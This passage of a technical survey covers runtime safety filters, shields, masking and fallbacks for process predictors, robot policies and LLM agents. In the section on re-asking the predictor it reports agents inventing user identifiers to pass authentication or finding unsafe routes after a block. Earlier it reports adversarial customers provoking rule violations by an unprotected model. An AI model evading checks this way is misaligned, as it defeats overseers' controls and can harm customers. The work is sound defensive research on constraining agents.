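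More recent methods learn the safety estimate. *ProSh* (2025) trains a *critic*, a network that estimates future risk, and its formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a critic to estimate whether a whole multi-step manoeuvre will finish safely, because shields that check only a step or two ahead miss later dangers. They report considerably safer training with no loss of task performance. However, a learned critic can be wrong in ways that a computed winning region cannot, which makes the filter subject to some of the same unreliability as the recommender it checks.

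### Making sure something good happens

A shield that enforces only safety rules would let a warehouse robot hold a parcel forever. Guaranteeing progress is harder because it is unclear when the shield should step in. As with Ray's gates, a shield that guarantees progress must sometimes override an agent that would have complied on its own. Cano Córdoba shows that this is true even when the rule only requires a certain action to occur at least once.

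*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) computes three kinds of constraint from the game: actions that the system must never take, actions that it must eventually stop taking, and *live groups*. If the system keeps returning to the states where a live group is available, it has to keep taking some action from that group. The shield adjusts the learned policy's probabilities so that these actions gradually become more likely while the system isn't taking them. To the probability of each action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of visits since the system last took an action from the group, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. It also sets any probability at or below a small threshold θ to zero.

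Suppose a robot delivers its parcel with probability 0.1 and does something else with probability 0.9. Each visit without a delivery adds γ = 0.5 to the weight of delivering, and the threshold θ = 0.05 removes any action whose probability falls to that level. After three visits without a delivery, the weight of delivering is 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.6, and its probability is 1.6/2.5 = 0.64. After 34 visits, the probability of the alternative has fallen to 0.05, so the threshold removes it and delivery is certain. A higher γ makes delivery certain sooner, but the policy does worse on whatever else it was optimising.

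The method adjusts the probabilities the policy assigns to actions. If the policy puts all its probability on one forbidden action, the shield sets that action to zero and no action has any probability left. Anand and colleagues avoid this by giving every action a small probability beforehand.

They tested the shield on a simulated lunar lander whose policy had learned to land safely but not on any particular spot. Across 200 runs, it landed on the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a safety shield and 87% with theirs. The shield had no formal guarantee in this test because it modelled the lander's complicated motion as moves on a 60 × 60 grid. The guarantee does hold in a cooking game with a known, finite model, where computing the shield for 2.2 million states took about an hour.

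### Advising people who may ignore the advice

All these shields control which actions are taken, but with a process recommender the clerk usually decides, and one ignored recommendation can take the case out of the winning region. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) addresses this situation with a *consultant* that recommends a set of next actions, observes what the person does and updates its advice accordingly.

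The consultant gives two kinds of advice. The first lists the actions after which the rule can still be satisfied. The second lists the actions that start a loop that satisfies the rule and returns to the current state, which matters for processes that never end. For example, a telephone system has to start up in the right order and then keep passing calls to one of two employees. A wrong step during start-up goes against the first kind of advice and breaks the rule permanently. Leaving a caller unassigned goes against the second kind, but breaks the rule only if it continues for ever. Always following the first kind of advice, and from some point on always following the second as well, guarantees that the rule is satisfied.

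A consultant cannot always list every good option. If two destinations are both acceptable, a step towards either is good advice, but a person who keeps stepping towards one and then back towards the other never arrives. Fisman and Sudit solve this by having the consultant recommend only steps that shorten the distance to a destination.

A consultant is also weaker than a shield because it counts an action as good if *some* continuation satisfies the rule, even if the environment could prevent that continuation. The search for failing states uses the same test. A builder who expects interference from customers or suppliers could base the advice on the winning region instead, so that each recommended step is safe whatever they do.

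Fisman and Sudit also explain how to turn a consultant into an enforcer. The enforcer immediately replaces any action that goes against the first kind of advice, and starts to enforce the second kind at some later point. The theory doesn't specify that point, so the builder has to decide how long a caller can wait.

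## Supplying candidates that can pass

A filter can only choose among the candidates it receives. The purchase-order technique retrieves 5, 10 or 15 suffixes from its log and issues an unchecked prediction if none complies. Generating more candidates can make this fallback rarer. If each of k candidates fails independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.9, the technique would need the fallback 59% of the time with 5 candidates, 19% with 16 and about 0.1% with 64.

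Candidates for the same decision are not independent. They come from the same predictor and continue the same prefix, so they tend to share mistakes. Suppose that in 40% of situations every candidate fails, and that in the other 60% each candidate fails with probability 5/6. The average failure rate is still 0.9, but all 64 candidates fail in 40% of situations, and extra samples cannot lower that figure. Whenever the failure probability p varies between situations, the average of pᵏ is higher than the kth power of the average p, for any k above 1. A builder therefore has to measure how often *all* the candidates fail, because the failure rate of single candidates doesn't determine it.

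### A robot with 64 tries

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured this entirely in simulation for vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each candidate is a half-second sequence of ten actions, and the robot carries out five of them before the policy proposes new ones. A run counts as unsafe if an object that should stay put moves by more than 5 mm, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the arm collides with itself, or a carried object tilts by more than 15 degrees (30 degrees in the LIBERO-10 task set).

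The checker counts each candidate's violations by running it in an exact copy of the simulation, so no other model could predict them better. If the policy's first choice breaks no rule, the robot executes it. Otherwise the checker tries 15 more samples, and the robot executes the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, the checker also tries two short fallback movements: lifting the arm by about 2 cm, and lifting it while moving away from the nearest object that should not be moved.

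The filter raised safety for all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. For π₀.₅, the policy that Bolla studied most closely, the share of safe runs rose by 11.5 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial and by 23.5 points on LIBERO-10, from 70.5% to 94.0%. The intervention rates were only 3.6% and 4.9%, respectively. On LIBERO-10, the robot completed fewer tasks (83.0% instead of 88.0%), but the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

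Extra samples helped much less than the formula suggests. Of the decisions where the first choice was unsafe, 43% on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10 had no safe candidate among 64 samples. On LIBERO-Spatial, going from 16 samples to 64 reduced the number of such decisions by only a quarter. If samples failed independently, at a fixed rate that gave 43% at 64 samples, the reduction would have been almost half.

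Trying different movements produced safe options more often than drawing more samples. At 106 decisions where all 16 samples were unsafe, drawing fresh samples produced a safe option in 6% of cases, holding the arm still in 66%, and moving the arm first in 76%. At 171 decisions where 64 samples had failed, small systematic edits to the first choice produced a safe option in 76.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% for another 64 samples. However, when Bolla used these edits in place of the fallback movements in the finished filter, the share of safe runs did not rise, perhaps because it was already 93%.

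Bolla also ran the two parts of the filter separately. One version ranked the samples but had no fallback movements. The other compared the first choice only with the two fallback movements.

| Version of the filter | Gain in safe runs, LIBERO-Spatial | Gain in safe runs, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallbacks | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |
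| Ranking only | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |

The full filter and the version with only fallbacks differed by less than the margin of error, although the fallback-only version reduced task success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points instead of 5. For this policy, then, two simple movements from outside the predictor helped more than 15 further samples from it. Bolla did not repeat the comparison for the other policies.

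The filter is too slow for a real robot. When the first choice was unsafe, a check took 5 to 8 seconds on average, while the robot acts for only a quarter of a second between decisions.

### Recognising danger and choosing an action

Outside a simulator, a robot has no exact copy of the world to test candidates in, so its checker has to rely on a learned model or on estimates of where things are, both of which Bolla tested.

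The learned models included six *critics*, networks that estimate the probability that a candidate breaks a rule. Bolla trained them on the simulator's verdicts for 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the candidate as input, and the sixth received only the current situation. Each critic's score is the probability that it rates a random unsafe case as more dangerous than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

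Over all decisions together, the five critics scored between 0.778 and 0.864, but the sixth also scored 0.864 without any information about the candidate. A high overall score therefore shows mainly that a critic can recognise dangerous *situations*. When Bolla compared only the candidates for a single decision, the five critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than chance. Where the first choice was unsafe and a safe alternative existed, the best critic found a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick.

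One likely reason is that a critic can learn to rank candidates only from decisions that have both safe and unsafe ones, and just 1,641 of the training decisions did. Models that predict the future explicitly were no better. The video model Cosmos Policy had a median error of 6.5 mm in predicting the positions of objects that the robot disturbed, while assuming that nothing moves gave an error of 5.8 mm.

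Selection is also harmed by much smaller errors in the estimated positions of objects than detection is. With a median error of 2.35 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, the simulator still detected unsafe first choices almost perfectly, with a score of 0.95, but the rate at which it picked a safe alternative, where one existed, fell from 100% to 61%. When the filter controlled the robot, an error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain. Part of this loss occurs because the checker treats the rule as already broken if the estimate places an object more than 5 mm from its starting point, and then no longer flags new violations of that rule.

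The median error can also be misleading. An image-based estimator with a median error of 0.56 mm kept 6.5 points less of the safety gain than artificial random error with about the same median, probably because the estimator was occasionally far off. Its error on objects the robot should leave alone reached 3.4 mm at the 90th percentile, and its error on objects the robot handles was even larger.

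A filter for office procedures usually avoids this problem because it reads its state from a log, unless events arrive late or with wrong values. If a builder replaces the formal check with a learned one, a good detection score over a whole dataset does not show that the checker can pick the right candidate at a given moment.

### Removing forbidden steps during generation

A suffix predictor builds its output one event at a time, so it can apply the rules before it completes a forbidden candidate. With *masking*, the predictor runs every possible next activity through the automaton at each step, sets the probability of any that leads to a failing state to zero, and rescales the others to sum to one.

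The probabilities in this example come from Mezini and colleagues. Every a must eventually be followed by a b, and the prefix is ⟨c, a⟩. The network assigns 65% to b, 10% each to a and c, and 15% to ending the case. Ending the case now would break the rule permanently, so the mask removes that 15%. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.85 raises b to 76% and a and c to 12% each.

An early use of rules during generation was based on *beam search*, which extends several partial sequences in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones after each step. In *An Eye into the Future*, Di Francescomarino, Ghidini and colleagues (2017) gave LSTM predictors advance knowledge of how a case would unfold. According to Mezini and colleagues, this method modifies the beam search to select sequences that can still comply with a set of temporal rules. Its predictions were more accurate than a plain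 LSTM's on six real logs.

If the mask uses the failing states of all the rules combined, some permitted step always remains, and every completed suffix complies. But the generator might never complete a suffix. After ⟨c, a⟩, for example, it could produce c until it reaches its length limit, without producing the required b. A builder can prevent this by also masking any step after which the shortest compliant ending no longer fits within the limit.

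Masking distorts the predictor's probabilities. In the helpdesk example, let S stand for assigning a seriousness level, T for taking charge, R for resolving the ticket and C for closing it. Suppose that after the prefix ⟨S⟩, the network gives R a probability of 90% and T 10%. After R, it gives 90% to C, which is forbidden at that point, and 10% to T. After T, it always predicts R and then C.

| Suffix | Network's probability | After discarding forbidden suffixes | With masking |
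|---|---|---|---|
| R, C (forbidden) | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| R, T, C | 9% | 47% | 90% |
| T, R, C | 10% | 53% | 10% |

Masking leaves the probability of R at 90% because R is a permitted first step, even though most of that probability came from a forbidden suffix. The generator then produces (R, T, C) nine times as often as (T, R, C), although the network originally gave (T, R, C) a slightly higher probability. Sampling complete suffixes and discarding the forbidden ones keeps the permitted suffixes in the network's original proportions, but it takes about five samples (1/0.19) on average to get one that passes.

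The exact correction is to multiply the probability of each next step by the probability that a compliant suffix follows it. This gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for R and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for T. The second probability can rarely be computed for a neural network, so a builder would have to estimate it by sampling. Beam search is a remedy that needs less computation, provided it ranks sequences by the network's original probabilities. In this example, keeping two partial sequences at each step is enough to find (T, R, C).

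Masking also hides a useful warning. A network that puts 81% of its probability on a forbidden suffix is probably a poor guide to this case, but the masked output looks as confident as any other, so it makes sense to log how much probability the mask removes.

### Constrained tool calls: Agent-C

Agent-C, the subject of Kamath, Zhang and colleagues' *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), applies rules during generation to the tool calls of language-model agents. A typical rule is that an agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order. Agent-C works as follows:

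1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as how the customer paid for an order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls. A *solver*, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then checks whether some continuation of this record satisfies all the rules.
4. If one does, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C deletes the call and the model generates another, with a penalty on repeating the violation.
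5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C issues an error message in place of a call. The message has no effect on the tools, but it becomes part of the model's input for the next attempt.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to the next-action check. Agent-C cannot delete part of a reply and resume from there when it uses a commercial model that does not provide the probabilities of all possible tokens. Instead, it discards the whole reply and prompts the model again, which is ordinary sampling and filtering.

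Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record so far can still satisfy the rules, it still can after every call that Agent-C lets through. They assume that the facts about the tools are correct and that no other program changes them in the meantime. Like Ray's gates, Agent-C cannot make the agent fulfil its obligations. If the agent stops while a required call is outstanding, the run ends in an error state.

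The tests used simulated customers of a retailer and an airline. On the ordinary retail tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with the rules in 37.7% of runs without protection, 84.1% with the existing rule-based guardrail AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93.0% of these runs without protection. When customers tried to provoke violations, still without protection, its compliance fell to 23.5%, and it completed the harmful task in 29.4% of runs. With Agent-C, every model complied in every run of every test, and none completed a harmful task.

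The proof predicts a score of 100%, which covers only the formal rules. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the corresponding rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" and does not check whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks ownership, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as compliant.

The agents also completed more tasks without breaking the rules. Qwen3-32B's score on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, and Claude's from 76.5% to 80.5%. Because this score counts a task only if the agent obeyed the rules throughout, some of the increase may come from tasks that the unprotected agent also finished, but with a violation.

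Backtracking, which deletes only the faulty call, discards far fewer tokens than prompting the model again. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, Agent-C discarded 18 tokens per use of the model with backtracking and 257 without it. The score for completed tasks was 42.1% with backtracking and 36.5% without it. The checks still add time. Ordinary tasks took Qwen3-32B an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without protection.

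### Putting the rules into training

The methods above leave the predictor's habits alone and correct its output. Mezini and colleagues instead change what the network learns, so that fewer of its candidates fail in the first place. They train it to minimise

L = α·L_data + (1 − α)·L_rules,

where L_data penalises departures from the log, L_rules penalises rule-breaking, and α sets the balance between them. They propose two versions of L_rules.

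The *local* loss is computed on a real trace from the log. At each step, v is the total probability that the network assigns to activities leading to a failing state, and the loss is −log(1 − v). In the trace ⟨c, a, c, b⟩, there are two steps at which a b is still required, so the trace may not end there. The network gives ending the trace a probability of 15% at one of these steps and 20% at the other. Averaged over five steps, including the end of the trace, the loss is (−log 0.85 − log 0.80)/5 ≈ 0.077. Training lowers the loss by moving probability away from the premature ending.

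For the *global* loss, the network generates complete traces and is penalised more when fewer of them satisfy the rule. In the paper's example, three generated traces satisfy the rule with probabilities 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02, which average 0.33, so the loss is −log 0.33 ≈ 1.11. The probabilities are fractional because training needs small, smooth adjustments, so the method replaces each definite choice of activity with a close approximation that gives the alternatives a little weight.

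The local loss takes less compute and is more stable because it always starts from real prefixes. The global loss trains the network on its own output, including early mistakes. This is closer to how the predictor will operate but gives a noisier signal.

On the noisiest version of the sepsis log, the local loss raised compliance from 58.9% to between 97.8% and 98.8%, depending on α. The global loss raised it to 99.8% at α = 0.75, and also increased the predictions' similarity to the real cases from 68.1% to 72.6%. But too much weight on the rules can lead a network to predict compliant sequences that bear little resemblance to what will happen. With little noise and α = 0.05, the global loss produced perfect compliance, but similarity fell from 73.9% to 52.2%.

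These results probably overstate the method's performance a little. The authors mined the rules from the test cases and then removed every case that broke them, so the network received correct information about the cases it had to predict.

The filter is still needed after such training. If the rules change, the network has to be retrained, whereas a mask or filter applies the new rules at once. If the rules contradict each other, they have no effect on training, because no adjustment to the network can reduce the penalty. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) avoid the automata that this kind of training usually depends on, and report much better scalability. They tested their method on recognising events in image sequences, not on predicting suffixes.

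### Computing a compliant continuation

A planner can search for a compliant suffix directly, without the predictor. FRAIM, a tool for business processes, takes a prefix and a set of Petri nets and Declare rules, each with a penalty for violating it, and computes the suffix with the lowest total penalty. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) extends FRAIM to rules about data and time.

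The planner runs the automata for all the rules side by side, and its goal is to bring every automaton into an accepting state. Ordinary activities carry no penalty. Each automaton also has an artificial *reset* action, which returns it to its start state, carries a penalty, and represents one violation. If a compliant suffix exists, the planner can reach the goal without resets. Otherwise, it looks for the set of violations with the lowest total penalty.

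The paper's example is the treatment of a broken hip. Surgery must take place within 36 hours of the assessment if the patient's temperature is no higher than 37 °C. A patient who weighs 100 kg or more needs at least 100 micrograms of anaesthetic at least two hours before surgery. No X-ray may follow the decision to operate. Suppose staff assessed a patient with a temperature of 37 °C at hour 0, decided at hour 4 to operate, and took an X-ray at hour 16.

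The X-ray rule can no longer be satisfied, so a filter that checks all the rules together would reject every candidate. The planner accepts the penalty for one reset and continues under the other rules. Surgery must still begin by hour 36, and a heavy patient must receive the anaesthetic by hour 34.

The penalties need to be set carefully because the planner can break any rule if obeying it would incur a larger penalty. In their tests, Wittlinger and colleagues set a penalty of 1,000 for a violation and 10 for each unit of waiting time, by default an hour. With those values, breaking a rule incurs a smaller penalty than waiting more than 100 hours to obey it. A builder who wants a rule to be absolute can remove its reset action, but the planner will then sometimes find no plan.

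The planner may also avoid a rule by never triggering it. The authors point out that this can be the optimal choice when obeying the rule would mean waiting. Avoiding the trigger is legitimate if it is an optional activity. If the trigger is a fact such as the patient's weight, the builder has to set its value in the input, or the plan may comply only for a lighter patient.

The planner spends most of its time translating the problem into its internal form. Across 336 test configurations, translation took between about 2 and 34 seconds, while the search itself took at most 1.1 seconds. The tests used artificial processes with 13 activities, at most seven declarative rules and prefixes of up to four events. Waiting half a minute is acceptable for many office cases but not for a moving robot.

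Planning does not use the predictor's estimates of what is likely. Since every ordinary activity has zero weight, the planner does not favor a suffix that staff often follow over one that nobody has tried. In principle, a builder could weight each activity by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which would make the compliant plan with the lowest total weight the most probable one. But a neural network's probabilities depend on the whole history of the case, and the planner's states record only what is needed to check the rules, so beam search with a mask is the practical approximation.

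As with any suffix, the system should compute the plan again after each event, because patients or customers may not follow it.

Planning is slow and has no information about likelihood, so it is best used only when every sampled candidate has failed. With high enough violation penalties, it finds a compliant suffix if one exists. If none exists, it identifies the rules that can be broken for the lowest penalty, and a person can decide whether to break them.

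## What to do when every candidate is rejected

When every candidate is rejected, Weinzierl and colleagues fall back on the network's own prediction. But there are four possible reasons why every candidate might be rejected, and a response that suits one may be useless or dangerous for another. For example, generating more candidates helps if the list was poor, but not if no compliant action exists.

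### Finding the cause

The simplest cause is a candidate list that is too short or too uniform. In the helpdesk process, let S again stand for assigning a seriousness level, T for taking charge, R for resolving the ticket and C for closing it. After ⟨S⟩, the suffixes (C), (R, C) and (S, R, C) all fail because nobody takes charge, but (T, R, C) would pass. To test for this, the filter tries every activity in the model for one step from the current state, including those the predictor didn't propose. If any of them leads to a state that is not failing, a compliant continuation exists. The test must also include ending the case, which is the only compliant choice after ⟨R, C⟩. For continuous actions such as steering angles, a solver can search for a compliant value.

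Another cause is a prefix that has already broken a rule. In ⟨R, C, R⟩, somebody worked on a ticket after closing it, and no later event can undo that. The filter can detect this by replaying the prefix through each rule's own automaton. If an automaton ends in its failing state, the filter can report which rule the prefix broke.

Sometimes the prefix has broken no rule, but no compliant action is left. After ⟨S, R, C⟩, for example, nothing can satisfy both the rule about taking charge and the closing rule. This is the cause when no action passes even though no single automaton has failed. An office case reaches this state only if a clerk ignores the advice or an event arrives from outside, because a filter in control would have blocked C. Physical systems reach it more easily. The car that waited a second too long to brake had not yet broken the two-second rule, but every action still open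 to it would break that rule.

A wrong or over-strict model can produce any of these results, so no run-time test can identify it with certainty. Suppose a discovery algorithm has turned the habit of sending a courtesy email before closing a ticket into a rule, and the mail server is down. Every suffix that closes the ticket without an email then fails. To find the rule responsible, the builder removes the rules one at a time and repeats the check. If the candidates pass without the email rule, that rule alone is blocking them, and somebody who knows the process has to decide whether it is justified. The running system shouldn't drop the rule automatically, because a justified rule would give the same test result.

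### Issuing the prediction anyway

A fallback action that is not checked against the formal model needs no extra computation and always gives the user a recommendation. It is safe only if the rules are advisory or something else checks the action before it takes effect. It typically fails by recommending the same step that got the candidates rejected, such as closing a ticket that nobody has taken charge of.

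The next-action check removes much of this risk with a single table lookup. After ⟨S⟩, the system can still issue R, the first step of (R, C), but it needs another fallback if the prediction is (C).

If the model is over-strict, the raw prediction may well be the best option. But the filter cannot distinguish a false block from a justified one while the case is running, so possible over-strictness is a reason to correct the model rather than ignore it.

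### Taking a compliant action from outside the list

If the tests find a compliant action that the predictor missed, the system can take it. This is safe if the system can carry out the action and no outside event can force a violation afterwards, which means the next state must lie in the winning region. Finding such an action takes one check per available action in a small model and a search or a solver call in a large one.

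The typical failure is choosing an action that is safe but useless, such as repeatedly assigning a seriousness level to the same ticket. A simple remedy is to prefer the action with the shortest compliant path to the end of the case.

### Doing nothing

Blocking the action and waiting is safe if the rules restrict only what the system sends out. For example, if a rule allows payments only to approved recipients, a blocked payment adds no event to the trace, so the automaton stays in its current state and the assistant can wait indefinitely.

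A car cannot wait in this sense, because it keeps moving without a new command. A system with deadlines cannot either, because the passage of time is itself an event. Suppose somebody must take charge of a critical ticket within four hours. An automaton for this rule needs a clock, and each tick moves it closer to its failing state even if nobody touches the ticket.

A builder can test whether waiting is safe by adding "no action" to the model as an ordinary action, along with every event that may happen meanwhile, such as clock ticks, customers' messages and other vehicles' movements. Waiting is safe for as long as none of these events can make a violation unavoidable.

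Blocking an agent's actions usually means it makes less progress on its tasks. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules that stop a simulated household robot before a dangerous step, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot no longer completed any of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which a filter raised an agent's task success by blocking tool calls that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task unrecoverable.

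A more common failure is a standstill. A predictor that receives the same input tends to propose the same action, and the filter rejects it again.

### Handing over to a backup controller

If waiting is dangerous, the system needs a safe state and a reliable way to reach it. A *backup controller* is a simple, trusted policy for this purpose, such as braking to a halt. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a backup controller and an *invariant set*, a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. For a pole balanced on a cart, the invariant set could be a range of positions close to upright.

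Before each action, the shield forecasts the states that would follow if the learned policy took one action and the backup controller then ran for N steps. If every forecast state is safe and the last one is in the invariant set, the shield allows the learned action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

The shield therefore allows an action only if it has verified that recovery will still be possible afterwards. When it later rejects a proposal, the recovery it verified one step earlier is still available. Without this check, a backup controller that takes over after a rejection may act too late, as the brakes did in the motorway example.

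The forecasts come from a learned statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. If the check at step t is wrong with probability at most εₜ, the probability of any violation in a run is at most the sum of the εₜ. With εₜ = 0.0001 at every step, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of no violations. This bound assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Early in training they were not, and violations occurred. At the end of training, the shielded agent committed no violations in any of the ten test tasks.

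One of these tasks, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, also exposed the method's main weakness. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright for the whole run but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the invariant set. If the set is small, the shield classifies most of the learned policy's actions as unrecoverable, and the backup controller takes over permanently.

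Language-model systems typically lack certified operating regions and verified fallback policies with formal conditions for switching, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026). For a customer-service agent, a modest version of such a fallback would be a fixed script that saves the conversation, opens a ticket and makes no other changes.

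### Four fallbacks near a battery terminal

A *retreat* is simpler than a full backup controller. It moves the system away from the danger without proof that the system will end up safe. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a retreat with three other fallbacks while keeping the rule fixed.

In the simulation, a robot arm carries an object past a battery module with two exposed terminals. A conductive object close to both terminals at once can short-circuit the battery. A frozen vision-language-action policy controls the arm, and the filter forecasts each proposed movement three control steps ahead. For the main comparison, the terminals are 50 mm apart and at the height where the robot carries the object. A run is hazardous if the object ever comes within 20 mm of both terminals.

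The "both terminals" rule rejects movements that bring the load within 20 mm of both terminals. The "either terminal" rule rejects movements that bring it within 10 mm of either one. Each rule was combined with these fallbacks:

- **Holding** cancels the commanded change of position.
- **Retreat** moves the load in the permitted direction that gains the most clearance.
- **Sampled search** tries a fixed list of movements, ordered from small changes to the command up to a pure escape, and takes the first permitted one.
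- **Barrier projection** looks for the permitted movement u′ closest to the command u. It minimises ‖u′ − u‖² subject to h(u′) ≥ (1 − α)h₀, where h is the clearance beyond the rule's margin, h₀ is its current value and α is the share that one movement may use up.

The results come from 192 matched runs per condition:

| Fallback | Success, "both" rule | Hazardous runs, "both" rule | Success, "either" rule | Hazardous runs, "either" rule |
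|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 45.3% | 15.6% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 51.6% | 35.9% |

Retreat removed most of the hazard with almost no drop in task success. Holding was no safer and completed only a third as many tasks. The filter also intervened more often with holding, at about 21% of steps compared with 2% for retreat, presumably because the load stayed near the terminals and the policy kept proposing the same movement.

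Barrier projection and sampled search are meant to change the command as little as possible. Both left far more hazard than retreat did, without a significant gain in success. Under the "either terminal" rule, sampled search produced more hazardous runs than no filter at all. Cao and colleagues explain that a small correction keeps the load near the edge of the forbidden zone, where repeated movements add to the risk. As evidence, they report that the hazard under a third rule, which combines the other two, rose from 10.9% to 17.7% when they let barrier projection use up more of the remaining clearance (α = 0.9 instead of 0.5).

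The choice of thresholds probably contributed as well. Under the "either terminal" rule, a load 15 mm from both terminals passes the filter but counts as hazardous, so a fallback that stays close to the filter's boundary is bound to score badly. The thresholds don't explain the result for the "both terminals" rule, whose margin equals the hazard threshold. Forecasting errors are a more likely reason there, since the forecast assumes the load doesn't rotate.

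In 9.0% of its interventions, barrier projection found no movement that met its condition and reverted to holding. A fallback that searches for an action therefore needs a second fallback in case the search fails.

Retreat also did best with a second policy, which carried a bowl. Under the "either terminal" rule, it reduced hazardous runs from 9.4% to 6.2%, while the other three fallbacks left the figure unchanged. But retreat depends on accurate measurements. Random errors of typically 10 mm in the estimated size of the load raised the hazard under the same rule from 1.6% to 12.0%. Retreat also needs free space, because in a crowded workspace moving away from one hazard can mean moving towards another.

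The study used no real batteries and no electrical model, so its percentages are not estimates of short circuits in a recycling plant. But its finding that the fallback matters more than the exact form of the rule is consistent with Bolla's robot simulations, where two fixed fallback movements alone recovered most of the safety gain for the policy studied most closely.

### Asking the predictor again

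A language model can revise its proposal if it is told why the proposal failed. AgentSpec can return the violation to the model, which then plans a corrective action. *VeriGuard* (2025) offers a similar option, and can also block the action or end the task. In *Soteria* (2026), the error message also lists the actions currently available. In the paper's example, an agent tries to cancel a booking without a required check, receives the list and corrects itself in the next two steps.

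Asking the recommender again is safe if the rejected call had no effect and every new proposal goes through the full filter. Each attempt takes time and computation, so the builder should limit the number of attempts. A conventional suffix predictor cannot use an explanation of why its proposals were rejected, so asking it again only draws another sample.

Even language models often fail to recover after a rejection. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 8 of 25 rejections in airline tasks and none of 3 in retail tasks, though these samples are small. The paper recommends that a verifier provide a specific way to recover when it blocks an action. A filter with a behavioural model could provide the list of permitted actions or a complete compliant suffix.

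A model may also try to get around the rule. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that invented user identifiers to pass authentication checks, or found other unsafe routes after the filter blocked the direct one. The filter should therefore take the facts it needs from trusted records, never from the model's reply.

### Choosing the least serious violation

If some violation is unavoidable, the system can choose the least serious one. For the car that braked too late, that means braking fully, which leaves it a quarter of a second short of the two-second rule but avoids a crash.

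This fallback is acceptable only if the tests have confirmed that no compliant action exists and somebody has ranked the rules in advance. Counting violations is not enough, because two actions can break the same number of rules. After ⟨S, R, C⟩, for example, leaving the ticket closed breaks only the rule that somebody must take charge, and taking charge now breaks only the rule that nothing may happen after closing. The choice then depends on which rule matters more to the company. The penalties in the FRAIM planner are one way to record such a ranking.

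The typical failure is a badly chosen penalty. Rules that protect people from harm should rank above all considerations of cost and delay.

### Referring the decision to a person

A person can correct a false block, grant an exception or notice that the model is out of date. This works only if the decision can wait and the person learns which rule blocked the action and what the alternatives are.

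In Wang and colleagues' test of a programming agent, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers inspected each one carefully and found that 58 (17%) were harmless, including all 24 flagged for unsafe handling of stored objects, and allowed them to run. Referring rejected actions to a person can therefore also provide evidence that some rules are too strict. But a busy employee may start approving requests out of habit.

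The reviewers' workload grows with the fallback rate. If a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and refers 10% of them for review, at three minutes each, the reviews take ten hours a day. A builder who plans to rely on referral therefore first has to reduce how often every candidate is rejected.

### Proving that a safe action always exists

For some systems, a builder can prove before deployment that a total rejection will never leave the filter without an answer. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield *proper* if it can return a compliant action in every situation. In symbols, the rules φ must satisfy

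∀o ∀h ∃a: φ(a, o, h),

where o is the current observation, h is the shield's record of the past and a is an action. Rules with this property are *realizable*. This is a stronger requirement than being satisfiable, which means only that some combination of observations and actions complies.

A robot on a row of three cells can move one cell left or right or stay where it is. It may not leave the row or occupy a cell that it occupied one or two steps earlier. If it starts in the middle and moves left or right, it is stuck, because staying, returning and leaving the row are all forbidden. Each rule is realizable alone, but the two together are not. If the second rule covered only the previous step, the robot could always move to a neighbouring cell, and the two rules would be realizable together.

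For a finite model, computing the winning region answers the question. Kim and colleagues extend the check to continuous positions and speeds. In general, such a check may never finish if the rules refer to earlier values, but Kim and colleagues prove that it does finish if the current state and the chosen action fully determine the next values that the rules refer to. The robot's motion must therefore be predictable, at least in the respects that matter for safety.

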